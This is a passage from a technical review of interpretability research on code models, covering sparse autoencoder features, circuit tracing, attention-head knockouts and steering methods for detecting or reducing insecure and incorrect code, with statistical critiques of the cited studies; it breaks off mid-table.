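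Tahimic and Cheng sorted programs into correct and incorrect groups by whether they passed their tests. Before scoring features, they removed those that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text. One of their scores is the share of correct programs on which a feature is active minus the share of incorrect ones. Another is a t-statistic that compares the feature's average strength in the two groups. They kept the sign of the scores, which shows whether a feature is more associated with correct or incorrect programs.

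With roughly 16,000 features in each of 26 layers, Tahimic and Cheng had more than 400,000 candidates. The highest t-statistic among that many independent random scores would be about 4.6, and their two best features had 5.1 and 5.7. The filter reduces the number of candidates, but the ranking alone is still weak evidence. A selected feature has to be tested on data that wasn't used to select it, and Tahimic and Cheng set aside 40% of their problems for this.

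Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the tokens whose logits it raises, but both can mislead. In the Java study, one GPT-2 Small feature was most active where a function joins strings to build a database address. The function's bug is an extra slash when the database name is missing. The buggy and fixed versions both join strings, so "string joining" describes the feature at least as well as "bug".

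A name is a prediction about new code, and a researcher can test it like one:

1. Write down the name and what it implies before looking at new examples.
2. Collect programs with the flaw in different forms and languages, programs that share its vocabulary but are safe, and unrelated text.
3. Count how often the feature is active on each group, and calculate its precision and recall for the named idea.
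4. Steer with the feature and check whether the code changes as the name implies.

In Tahimic and Cheng's work, the last step showed that a feature in layer 25 had been mislabelled. They had picked it because it was active more often on problems that the model got wrong. But the tokens it favoured were mostly variations of the word "eight", and steering with it made the model write the digit 8 over and over.

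### Detecting bugs in Java functions

The Java study tested whether SAE features can help find bugs in existing code, so the models only read functions. The bugs were of all kinds, so the results aren't specific to security. Melo, Mamede and colleagues took 740 pairs of buggy and patched functions from three datasets, ranked the features on the training pairs, and used the top ones as inputs to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

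The best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on a Java version of HumanEval with artificial bugs. Half the functions in each dataset are buggy, so the HumanEval result is no better than always answering "buggy", which gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67. The 0.89 on GitBug-Java is a rough figure because the dataset has only 90 pairs, and a fifth of them is 36 functions.

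The features did better than three fine-tuned models and classifiers that used only word counts. But the study included no classifier trained directly on the activations, so it can't show that the sparse features add anything to what a linear probe would find.

### SAGE and the "submerged" vulnerability signal

Shan and colleagues did make this comparison. Their method, SAGE, also detects vulnerabilities in existing code. They argue that models represent vulnerabilities, but that much stronger signals about what the code does mask those representations. They call this "signal submersion".

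One piece of evidence is that the difference between the average activations of vulnerable and safe code is less than 5% as long as the overall average activation. This ratio says little by itself, because a classifier can simply subtract an average that all programs share. What matters is how much programs vary along the direction that separates the two groups, and Shan and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

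$$\text{SNR} = \frac{(\mu_{\text{vuln}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})^2}{\text{Var}_{\text{vuln}} + \text{Var}_{\text{safe}}}$$

Suppose that vulnerable functions average 104 along this direction and safe ones average 100. If the standard deviation in each group is 1, the ratio is 16 / 2 = 8 and a simple threshold separates the groups almost perfectly. If the standard deviation is 20, the ratio is 16 / 800 = 0.02 and the groups overlap almost completely. In the four models they tested, this ratio rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the last ones. This pattern supports their claim better and is a good reason not to look for the signal only in the last layer.

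An ordinary SAE may not recover such a weak signal, because it is trained to reconstruct the activation as a whole, and leaving out something small and rare adds little to the reconstruction error. SAGE therefore adds a third term to the loss, which penalises the SAE when a linear classifier on its features mislabels the training code. The table shows what each step added for Llama3.1-8B. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

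| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.418 | 0.162 | −0.017 |
| SAE trained without labels | 0.598 | 0.180 | 0.070 |
| Full SAGE | 0.751 | 0.216 | 0.118 |

Even without labels, the SAE beat the linear probe, and adding labels improved it further. But most of the gain is on BigVul, an older dataset, and earlier research on PrimeVul found that only 24% to 60% of the labels in datasets of that generation were correct. On PrimeVul, which has better labels, 18% of the functions that SAGE flagged were vulnerable, and it found 32% of the vulnerable ones. On PreciseBugs, where the test code dates from after January 2023, 25% of the flagged samples were vulnerable, compared with about 20% of all samples.

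The paper's headline gain of 318% on unseen data is an increase from 0.028, which Claude Opus 4.5 scored with a prompt, to 0.118, and both scores are close to what guessing would produce.

An SAE trained without labels only has to describe the model's activations. The extra term means that SAGE's features also have to fit the labels, so they can pick up anything in the training data that correlates with a "vulnerable" label. Shan and colleagues removed near-duplicates to reduce this risk but don't claim to have eliminated it. Training a network of the same size without the sparsity term would show whether sparsity matters or whether any larger classifier would do as well.

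About 220 features were enough to reach 95% of SAGE's best performance, but the paper doesn't name them. SAGE is therefore evidence that middle layers contain usable information about vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show what that information is.

### Features in a model that is writing code

Tahimic and Cheng studied a model while it was writing code, but they looked at functional correctness rather than security. Gemma-2-2b wrote solutions to basic Python problems at temperature 0, and 29.9% passed all their tests. One feature predicted incorrect solutions with an F1 score of 0.821, which they call reliable, while another predicted correct solutions with a score of only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

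The difference in F1 score mostly reflects how often the model fails. Because 70.1% of solutions are incorrect, always answering "incorrect" would give an F1 score of 0.824, slightly better than the feature that predicts incorrect code. Always answering "correct" would give 0.460, which the feature that predicts correct code beats despite having the lower F1 score of the two. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, which suggests that both are weak predictors.

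Steering with a third feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect solutions and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it would fix about 28 and break about 44. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a failure. But the precision and recall they report for that feature imply that it flagged about 98% of all solutions, including nearly all the correct ones. Without a stricter threshold, steering only the flagged solutions would therefore be nearly the same as steering all of them.

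They also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write the third feature's direction into the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. However, the altered model often produced only comments or nothing, so the direction may be necessary for writing any code, not just correct code.

Researchers from the National University of Singapore and their partners presented THEA at the ICSE 2026 software engineering conference. The tool looks for a model's stored representations that contribute to vulnerable code and tries to separate them from the rest. When the model is about to use one of them during generation, THEA changes it. With Llama 3.1 on CyberSecEval, this improved security by about 15% overall across 30 types of weakness. It reduced buffer overflows (CWE-120) by 43%, SQL injection by 30% and predictable random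 numbers (CWE-338) by 11%.

Where the reduction is small, THEA's developers propose using the same representations to warn the user instead. The figure for CWE-338 is hard to interpret because security didn't matter in many of CyberSecEval's original prompts for that weakness.

The THEA paper concludes that models learn vulnerable patterns and actively use them. The code changed after a change inside the model, which supports this conclusion. But a model can learn to call `strcpy` because C programmers often do, without representing the call as a flaw.

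### Lost signals, doubtful names and simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder's features may leave out the signal a researcher is looking for. If a probe trained on the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, can distinguish secure code from insecure code, the features have missed some of that signal. Researchers can also replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and check whether it writes insecure code at the same rate. Adding labels to the autoencoder's training, as SAGE does, can recover a weak signal, but the features are then no longer an independent description of the model.

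Feature names may also be less informative about the model than they seem. Melo, Mamede and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and others that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produce features that look about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature's examples can therefore look coherent because of patterns in the text alone. Running the same analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of a result depends on what the model has learned.

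Features can also respond to unrelated things. Tahimic and Cheng's error feature favoured tokens such as "None", which fits something missing, but also words from several foreign languages. SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run can produce a different dictionary. A security feature is more credible if a similar one appears in both runs.

Simpler methods sometimes do better than SAEs. The Java study cites work by Chaudhary and Geiger in which single neurons separated geographical facts better than SAE features did, and an experiment by Farrell and others in which conventional methods were better at making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. Neither result concerns code, and SAGE did better than a linear probe, which is a simpler method.

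A defender of SAEs can also reply that accuracy isn't their main purpose. Unlike a probe, which gives one score, a sparse code lists the active features, so a researcher can test each of them. This is an advantage only if the features' names remain accurate on new code.

### Tracing a verdict through Gemma-2-2b

SAE features show what a model represents at one layer. Circuit tracing tries to show how features in early layers lead to features in later ones and then to an answer. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE and uses a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input. It then estimates how much each active feature contributes to later ones and draws the strongest connections as a graph.

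*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) applied circuit tracing to vulnerability detection. It used Gemma-2-2b to classify 472 existing C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. In the graph for one buffer overflow, 16.1% of the 9,944 nodes examined were active. The paper describes this as detection using only 16% of the model's capacity, but the figure comes from a single function, and transcoders are designed to keep most features inactive.

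The main finding comes from a separate analysis of the attention heads. For each head, Al Atiiq and colleagues calculated

$$I_h = (m_{\text{vuln}} - m_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(H_{\text{safe}} - H_{\text{vuln}})$$

where $m$ is the average of the head's highest attention weight and $H$ is the entropy of its attention, which is higher when the head spreads its attention over many tokens. A negative score means that the head focuses more sharply on safe functions. The five heads they rank highest all had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49. They conclude that the model mainly recognises safe patterns, such as a bounds check, and calls a function vulnerable if it doesn't find one.

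If this is right, the model would raise false alarms on safe code that looks unusual. Most C programmers check a length with an `if` statement before copying data, but a project might have its own copying function that does the check internally. The model would flag a call to that function because it contains no safe pattern the model recognizes. To avoid this, the model would need more varied examples of safe code, rather than more examples of vulnerable code. An attacker could also make vulnerable code look safe to the model by adding an irrelevant bounds check.

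The study's own numbers cast doubt on this explanation. Al Atiiq and colleagues disabled parts of the model and tested it again on functions that it had originally judged correctly:

| Disabled part | Vulnerable functions still detected | Safe functions still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One of the five attention heads (head 2 in layer 0) | 61.5% | 95.1% |

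Without a head that recognises safe code, the model should call more safe functions vulnerable. Instead, it mostly began to call vulnerable functions safe.

The percentages in this test are consistent with a set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions that the model originally judged correctly, it had detected 35% of the vulnerable functions and recognised 94% of the safe ones. The model seems to answer "safe" unless something in the code suggests a flaw, so it might also accept safe code written in an unfamiliar form. A model that answered "vulnerable" whenever it found no familiar safeguard would be expected to mislabel many safe functions and miss few vulnerable ones.

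Differences in function length could explain the attention scores. The study reports between 25,000 and 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions and between 5,000 and 15,000 for safe ones. A layer's output has only 2,304 values per token, so these counts must be totals over many tokens, and the vulnerable functions may have been longer. In a longer function, a head has more tokens to spread its attention over, which would make it look less focused even if the head had nothing to do with security.

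A direct test of whether the model recognises only familiar safe patterns would use three versions of each function, all about equally long: one with a familiar safeguard, one with an unusual but effective safeguard, and one with none. If it does, it should flag the second version about as often as the third.

Such a test would still concern how a model judges finished code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* cites a 2026 study by He and others that used graphs of this kind to diagnose functional errors in code that a model writes itself. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026), a thesis outline, goes further and claims that defects in generated code can be traced to circuits behind the choice of specific tokens. In the order route, that would mean finding the features and heads that favour the quote mark over the question mark as the next token at the bracket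 after `VALUES`.

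## Testing whether an internal signal causes insecure code

Probes, mean-difference directions and sparse autoencoders can all detect signals that have no effect on what the model writes. A common test for an effect is the knockout, in which researchers set the output of one component, such as an attention head, to zero and check whether this changes how likely the model is to write secure rather than insecure code.

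### Information that a model holds but does not use

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tiny example. A network adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. It first computes three internal values, then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

$$0 \times (i+j) + 1 \times (i+j+k) + 0 \times k = i+j+k$$

A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first internal value, but changing that value never affects the output because its weight is zero.

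Larger networks also hold information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes could still predict the tense of new sentences from these models' representations with 78–83% accuracy, about the same as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. A code model could likewise retain information about MD5's bad reputation from its training text without using it to choose a hash function.

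In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses such information by removing it. The model was BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. A probe identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but deleting this information left the accuracy of BERT's word predictions unchanged at 94%. (When the word to predict was hidden from BERT, the deletion lowered accuracy by about one point.) Deleting parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%.

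As a control, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions in each test. For parts of speech, this only lowered the accuracy to 90%, so the grammatical information itself mattered. Deleting the 738 directions for grammatical relations between words lowered accuracy to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12%. Without this control, the drop to 7% would have wrongly looked like strong evidence that grammatical relations matter.

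A direction can also affect the output even though many of the features it aligns with matter little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The paper's headline result is that removing shared features changed up to 27% of the answers. The shared features had a much smaller lead on data not used to rank the features, where removing 28 of them changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features that only the probe relied on and 1.0% for random ones.

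### Knocking out one attention head

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, by Yan and Yao, applies the knockout test to insecure code. It works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and two finished continuations, one secure and one insecure.
2. Feed the model the prompt and the secure continuation, and record the log-probability it gives each token of the continuation. Average these values, then do the same for the insecure continuation. The model doesn't write anything in this step. It only scores fixed text, which researchers call teacher forcing.
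3. Subtract the insecure average from the secure one. The result is the margin, which is positive if the model prefers the secure version.
4. Set the output of one attention head to zero at every token of the continuation, and calculate the margin again.
5. Average the change in the margin over many pairs.

If $p$ is the prompt, $s$ the secure continuation and $v$ the insecure one, with $|s|$ and $|v|$ tokens, the margin is

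$$\delta = \frac{\log P(s \mid p)}{|s|} - \frac{\log P(v \mid p)}{|v|}$$

and the effect of head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = \text{average over pairs of } \big(\delta_{h=0} - \delta_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here are some invented values for the order route:

| Knocked out | Secure average | Insecure average | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 | |
| Head A | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
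| Head B | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Head C | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0 |

Without head A, the model is more likely to use string joining, so head A promotes secure code. Head B promotes insecure code. Head C helps the model write both kinds of code but doesn't affect which kind it writes.

The change of −0.06 for head A looks small because it is an average per token. If both continuations have 20 tokens, the total change is −1.2, which multiplies the probability of the insecure version relative to the secure one by about 3.3 ($e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$). If the continuations had 200 tokens and the whole effect occurred at the bracket after `VALUES`, the same total change would average −0.006 per token. The test can therefore rank a head that determines whether the model writes a quote mark or a question mark below one that slightly affects style throughout the function.

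Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value, since it has no special meaning for an activation (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). Suppose one entry of a head's output is 5.2 on the secure version and 4.8 on the insecure one. Both values are 0.2 away from their average of 5, while zero is 5 away from it. Setting the entry to zero removes the small difference along with everything else the entry contributes, whereas replacing it with the average removes only the difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors replacements of this kind because they keep the model closer to its usual activations.

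Removing a head can also understate its importance, because other parts of the model can compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up for the other 0.3.

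Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this happens because some components already counteract the head in the intact model and do so less once its signal is gone, not because the model has a special response to damage. They found this pattern for 52 of the 81 directions they tested in four models that judged statements true or false. They had chosen the directions for their links to words about truth, so the proportion may differ for other directions or for code.

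### Readable heads and causal heads

Yan and Yao compared knockouts with probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected Python tasks for five weaknesses: path traversal (CWE-22), cross-site scripting (CWE-79), code injection (CWE-94), improper certificate validation (CWE-295) and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502). For each task, they generated ten answers with an ordinary prompt and ten with an instruction to include a vulnerability, then labelled the answers with CodeQL.

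Yan and Yao matched secure answers with insecure ones to form 9,342 pairs. In 4,260 of them, both programs came from the ordinary prompt, and these pairs were used to train probes and calculate steering directions. In the other 5,082, the insecure program came from the prompt that asked for a vulnerability. These pairs were used only in the knockout test, and were included because the model rarely wrote insecure code for some weaknesses without being asked. Code written on request may differ from ordinary insecure code in other ways, so a head that responds to those differences could look relevant to security.

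Probes on whole layers classified 71–87% of the validation programs correctly, depending on the weakness. The best layer was between 9 and 11 for four weaknesses and layer 32, the last layer, for certificate validation. The paper doesn't state whether the training and validation sets shared tasks, so accuracy on new tasks may be lower.

Probe accuracy varied much more across individual heads. Probes reached 65% accuracy on 960 of the 1,024 heads for certificate validation and on none for path traversal.

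For each weakness, Yan and Yao then disabled the 256 heads with the best probes, one at a time. A head's probe rank had almost no relationship to its causal effect, with rank correlations between −0.072 and 0.023. The most influential head for each weakness ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. A researcher who kept only the 32 heads with the best probes would have missed it for all five weaknesses.

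The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons:

- It uses the signed effect. If half of the most readable heads strongly promoted secure code and the other half strongly promoted insecure code, the correlation could be zero even though readable heads mattered most. Correlating probe rank with the size of the effect, regardless of sign, would settle this.
- The test left out the 768 heads with the worst probes. A relationship across all heads could disappear within the top quarter, especially if their probe accuracies are all similar.

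Studies of other tasks suggest that the parts of a model where a signal is easiest to read may not be the parts that most affect its output. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many heads encode whether a model's reasoning is correct, but only a few carry this information to the output. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that steering heads that separated two classes well had no consistent advantage over steering random heads. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotion in models that process text, sound and images, and found that the layer where a probe works best is often not the layer where steering works best.

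### Steering at layers, readable heads and causal heads

If the heads with the largest causal effects matter more than the heads with the best probes, steering the first group should change the code more. Yan and Yao tested this with mean-difference directions on 274 SeCodePLT tasks, 70 for path traversal and 51 for each of the other weaknesses. They added a direction at one whole layer, at the heads with the best probes, or at the heads with the largest causal effects. The last column shows DuoSteer, their method for steering towards both security and correctness.

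In each cell, the first number is the percentage of programs that CodeQL flagged for the targeted weakness, and the second is the percentage that GPT-4.1 judged functionally correct.

| Weakness | Unsteered | Whole layer | Probe-ranked heads | Causal heads | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 32.9 / 72.9 | 28.6 / 70.0 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| CWE-79 | 54.9 / 90.2 | 23.5 / 74.5 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
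| CWE-94 | 51.0 / 25.5 | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| CWE-295 | 5.9 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 56.9 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| CWE-502 | 64.7 / 58.8 | 39.2 / 70.6 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |
| Average | 41.9 / 57.7 | 28.9 / 59.5 | 33.1 / 63.7 | 21.1 / 51.6 | 15.8 / 65.2 |

On average, the flagged share fell by 8.8 percentage points with probe-ranked heads, 13.0 with a whole layer, 20.8 with causal heads and 26.1 with DuoSteer. The paper's abstract gives 26.9 for DuoSteer, which doesn't match its table, and neither do the gaps between the other methods in its introduction.

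Causal heads, which were chosen by knockout, had a much larger effect on security than probe-ranked heads. However, they lowered the share of correct programs by 6.1 points on average, while probe-ranked heads raised it by 6.0. Yan and Yao calculate an overall score by multiplying the correct share by the unflagged share. Averaged over the five weaknesses, this score is 42.2% for both kinds of heads and 43.6% for a whole layer.

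The comparison of flagged shares isn't quite fair either, because Yan and Yao reported each method at the settings with the best combined score. For three of the five weaknesses, those settings pushed the causal heads more strongly than the probe-ranked ones. Comparing both methods at the same strength and with the same number of heads would isolate the effect of choosing different heads.

### Adding a correctness direction

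Yan and Yao suggest that steering towards security breaks programs because the security direction also disturbs parts of the model that govern correctness. For code injection, steering causal heads lowered the flagged share from 51.0% to 33.3%, but the correct share also fell, from 25.5% to 9.8%.

DuoSteer adds a second direction to counteract this. To find it, Yan and Yao compared working and non-working programs, using about 400 pairs for each weakness. CodeQL had rated both programs in each pair secure, so the difference should mainly reflect correctness. They used knockouts to choose heads for this direction, and added each direction at its own heads with its own strength. A single direction, found by comparing secure and correct programs with insecure and incorrect ones, had a lower combined score than DuoSteer for all five weaknesses. With the single direction, CodeQL flagged 49.0%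 of the programs for unsafe deserialisation, compared with none for DuoSteer.

The results differed greatly by weakness. For unsafe deserialisation, the number of flagged programs fell from 33 out of 51 to zero, although with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 7%. GPT-4.1 judged 94.1% of the steered programs correct, up from 58.8%. The share passing SeCodePLT's unit tests rose less, from 62.7% to 88.2%. For path traversal, steering brought no reliable gain. CodeQL flagged 21 of 70 programs, down from 23, and the number judged correct fell from 51 to 43. For certificate validation, CodeQL flagged only three programs before steering and four after, so any benefit came from correctness.

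The training pairs may explain part of this spread. For unsafe deserialisation, 71% of the fixes replaced a dangerous function with a safe one. A typical dangerous function is Python's `pickle.loads`, which can run an attacker's code. For path traversal, GPT-4.1 found no clear type of fix in 64% of the pairs. When the fixes vary this much, averaging them leaves little shared signal. Five weaknesses are too few to test this explanation properly. It also raises the possibility that the successful direction mostly makes the model avoid `pickle`, without reflecting any broader idea of security.

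The same method worked less well on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, where the flagged share fell by about 13 points on average. The combined score rose for all five weaknesses, but the gain was clearly larger than chance only for cross-site scripting.

Yan and Yao also tried listing likely pitfalls in the prompt. For Llama, this lowered the share of flagged programs by 25.0 points on average, almost as much as DuoSteer did. But it also lowered the share of correct programs by 17.6 points, whereas DuoSteer raised it by 7.5.

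Steering towards correctness doesn't always help. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. In one of them, DiffuCoder-7B, a direction that distinguished working from failing programs did not help the model write more working ones:

| Steering | Programs that passed their tests |
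|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Ten random directions, average | 42.9% |
| Towards working programs | 38.8% |
| Towards failing programs | 29.8% |

Miglani and colleagues suggest that one general direction is too coarse, because one program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm. DuoSteer uses a separate direction for each weakness, which may be why it worked better. But *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* claims that a single direction can make code more or less correct in two models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether one direction is too coarse.

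### Why the combined score is not a count of good programs

The combined score is $C(1-V)$, where $C$ is the share of programs that are correct and $V$ is the share that are flagged. This equals the share of programs that are both correct and unflagged only if correctness and flagging are independent.

Suppose that $C$ is 60% and $V$ is 40%, so 60 out of 100 programs are correct and 60 are unflagged. The score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, regardless of how much these two groups overlap. The true share of programs that are both correct and unflagged is 60% if the groups are identical, and 20% if they overlap as little as possible, because 60 + 60 exceeds 100 by 20.

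Correctness and security are unlikely to be independent. An empty program doesn't work, but it has no flaws for CodeQL to flag. A careless program may be both broken and insecure. Steering can also change how the two are related, so the score may rise or fall without any change in the number of programs that are both correct and secure.

The published rates do set limits on the true share:

| Weakness | Correct and unflagged, unsteered | Correct and unflagged, DuoSteer |
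|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 40.0–67.1% | 31.4–61.4% |
| CWE-79 | 35.3–45.1% | 78.4–82.3% |
| CWE-94 | 0–25.5% | 0–27.5% |
| CWE-295 | 35.3–41.2% | 53.0–60.8% |
| CWE-502 | 0–35.3% | 94.1% |

For CWE-79, CWE-295 and CWE-502, the ranges don't overlap, so DuoSteer produced more good programs on these tasks however the two rates are related. For CWE-22 and CWE-94, the rates alone don't show whether the number of good programs rose or fell. Yan and Yao have both labels for every program, so they could count the good ones directly, as Sternfeld and colleagues did in their study of small prompt changes.

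### Settings chosen on the evaluation tasks

Yan and Yao tried several strengths and numbers of heads on the evaluation tasks, then reported the best combination for each weakness, which favours combinations that did well by chance. With 51 tasks, one program changes a rate by 2 percentage points. DuoSteer probably benefits most from this selection because it has two strengths and two sets of heads to adjust.

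They acknowledge the problem and also report results with settings chosen on 100 separate pairs per weakness. The table shows the change in $C(1-V)$, in percentage points, compared with the unsteered model:

| Weakness | Settings chosen on evaluation tasks | Settings chosen on separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | −5.9 | −6.9 |
| CWE-79 | +38.4 | +35.2 |
| CWE-94 | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| CWE-295 | +17.2 | +11.0 |
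| CWE-502 | +73.3 | +73.3 |
| Average | +25.5 | +22.7 |

Most of the average gain remains, but nearly all of it comes from cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialisation. The paper gives no such results for the other steering methods, so their ranking still depends on settings chosen on the evaluation tasks.

The results also depend on how the model picks its tokens. The main experiments always used the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.7, DuoSteer's combined score for unsafe deserialisation fell from 94.1% to 39.6%, still well above the unsteered model's 9.7%. The score for cross-site scripting was much less affected, at 74.1%.

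### What knockout and steering leave open

Removing one head at a time can miss heads that work together. For example, if two heads both carry the information that a value came from a web form, and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Removing both could leave the model without that information. DuoSteer steers 32 or more heads at once, although Yan and Yao measured each head's effect separately.

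A knockout also reveals only part of a circuit. It can show that a head affects the margin, but not which earlier tokens the head draws on or what later layers do with its output. Yan and Yao acknowledge this and suggest tracing the connections between heads next.

Successful steering also does not prove that the steered signal originally caused the insecure code. A strong enough push towards `json` will keep a model from writing `pickle`, whatever made it favour `pickle` in the first place. Yan and Yao compared steering with prompting. In cases where listing the pitfalls in the prompt had turned insecure code into secure code, they measured how the prompt changed the output of the most influential head. The change was almost at right angles to the security direction, with an absolute cosine below 0.02. The model can therefore switch to secure code without that head's output moving in the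 direction used for steering. They measured only one head for each weakness, so the outputs of other heads may have moved in that direction.

The evidence also comes from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, writing short Python programs. The same heads, or even the same pattern, may not appear in a much larger model or in a large repository. As with other internal measurements, outsiders can't run the test on closed models.

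### Controls to ask for

A claim that an internal signal causes insecure code is more convincing if the study includes these controls:

- **Random directions.** Yan and Yao state that random directions did not reduce the flagged share, but they give no figures.
- **Random heads.** *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) attributes an effect to its chosen heads only if it exceeds the effect of equally many random heads from outside the circuit. Yan and Yao again report no figures, and argue that a random set would almost never include causal heads. But 32 heads drawn at random from 1,024 would on average include one of the 32 causal ones, so it is better to exclude those deliberately.
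- **The reversed direction.** A drop in security when researchers subtract the direction isn't enough by itself. In the experiment by Miglani and colleagues, the reversed direction did the most damage, but the original direction didn't help.
- **Unrelated tasks.** Steering against unsafe deserialisation should not affect a program that sorts a list. It also shouldn't stop a program from using `pickle` for a temporary file that nobody else can change. Yan and Yao tested only tasks that invite one of the five weaknesses.
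- **A second labeller.** CodeQL's labels determined both the security directions and the final scores, so a different method, such as security tests, should confirm the improvement.
- **Another replacement value.** If a head matters when a researcher sets its output to zero but not when the researcher uses its average output, the knockout may have disrupted the model in general.

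## Combining output rates with internal measurements in one evaluation

An insecure-code rate and an internal measurement can use the same tasks, programs and labels, so it makes sense to plan them together. Doing the least demanding steps first also saves effort. For example, if a change of prompt makes nearly all the code secure, a team may not need to study attention heads.

### Five steps for an open-weight model

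Before generating any code, the evaluator divides the tasks into three groups: one for training the probe and calculating directions, one for choosing settings such as the layer and the strength of steering, and one for the final results. All variants of a task belong in the same group. If the last group also includes weaknesses missing from the other two, the evaluator can test whether a remedy works on those weaknesses too.

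1. Measure the insecure-code rate with an ordinary prompt, and audit a sample of the labels. Count the working programs too, and break the results down by weakness. According to Iha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, prompts that mention security change which weaknesses occur without reliably reducing the total, and an overall rate would hide this.
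2. Change the prompt and measure again. Useful versions include a general reminder, the names of the relevant weaknesses and, as a control, the names of irrelevant ones. *Poster* (2026) describes a simple two-round design, in which eight models wrote code first from risky prompts and then from security-aware ones. At temperatures above 0, two programs can differ by chance, so the evaluator needs several per version. Sternfeld and colleagues drew ten, compared the number that passed with the results for the original prompt, and corrected for the large number of comparisons.
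3. Train a probe on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it has written any code, and compare it with a classifier that gets only the prompt's text. The probe needs enough examples of both outcomes. Sternfeld and colleagues trained one only where at least 10% of their prompt changes had altered the result.
4. Knock out heads or steer the model to test whether the signal affects the code, with random heads and directions as controls.
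5. Repeat step 1 on the final group of tasks, with and without the intervention. The probe can't measure success here. Steering along its direction changes the numbers it reads, so its score would improve even if the code stayed the same.

Suppose that step 5 uses 200 tasks with one program each, and that steering reduces the number of insecure programs from 40 to 24, with 22 programs becoming secure and 6 becoming insecure. The insecure-code rate falls by 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If the steered and unsteered programs had come from different tasks, the margin would have been about 7 points.

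Yan and Yao's *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* comes close to this sequence, using CodeQL's labels at the start and the end. They call the share of code that CodeQL flags a "detectable-vulnerability rate" because CodeQL misses an unknown number of flaws. Other studies without an audit could use the same term.

### 200 programs in a two-by-two table

The unsteered model in this example wrote 40 insecure programs and 160 secure ones. Suppose the probe from step 3 flags 75% of the insecure programs (its recall) and leaves 75% of the secure ones unflagged (its specificity). Wiryadi's probes were about this accurate on finished code with familiar weaknesses.

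| | Output insecure | Output secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Signal absent | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

(Each program needs its own prompt. Several samples from one prompt would have identical activations at its last token, and so the same probe score.)

Each cell has an obvious reading and some less obvious ones:

| Cell | Obvious reading | Other explanations | Tests that would help |
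|---|---|---|---|
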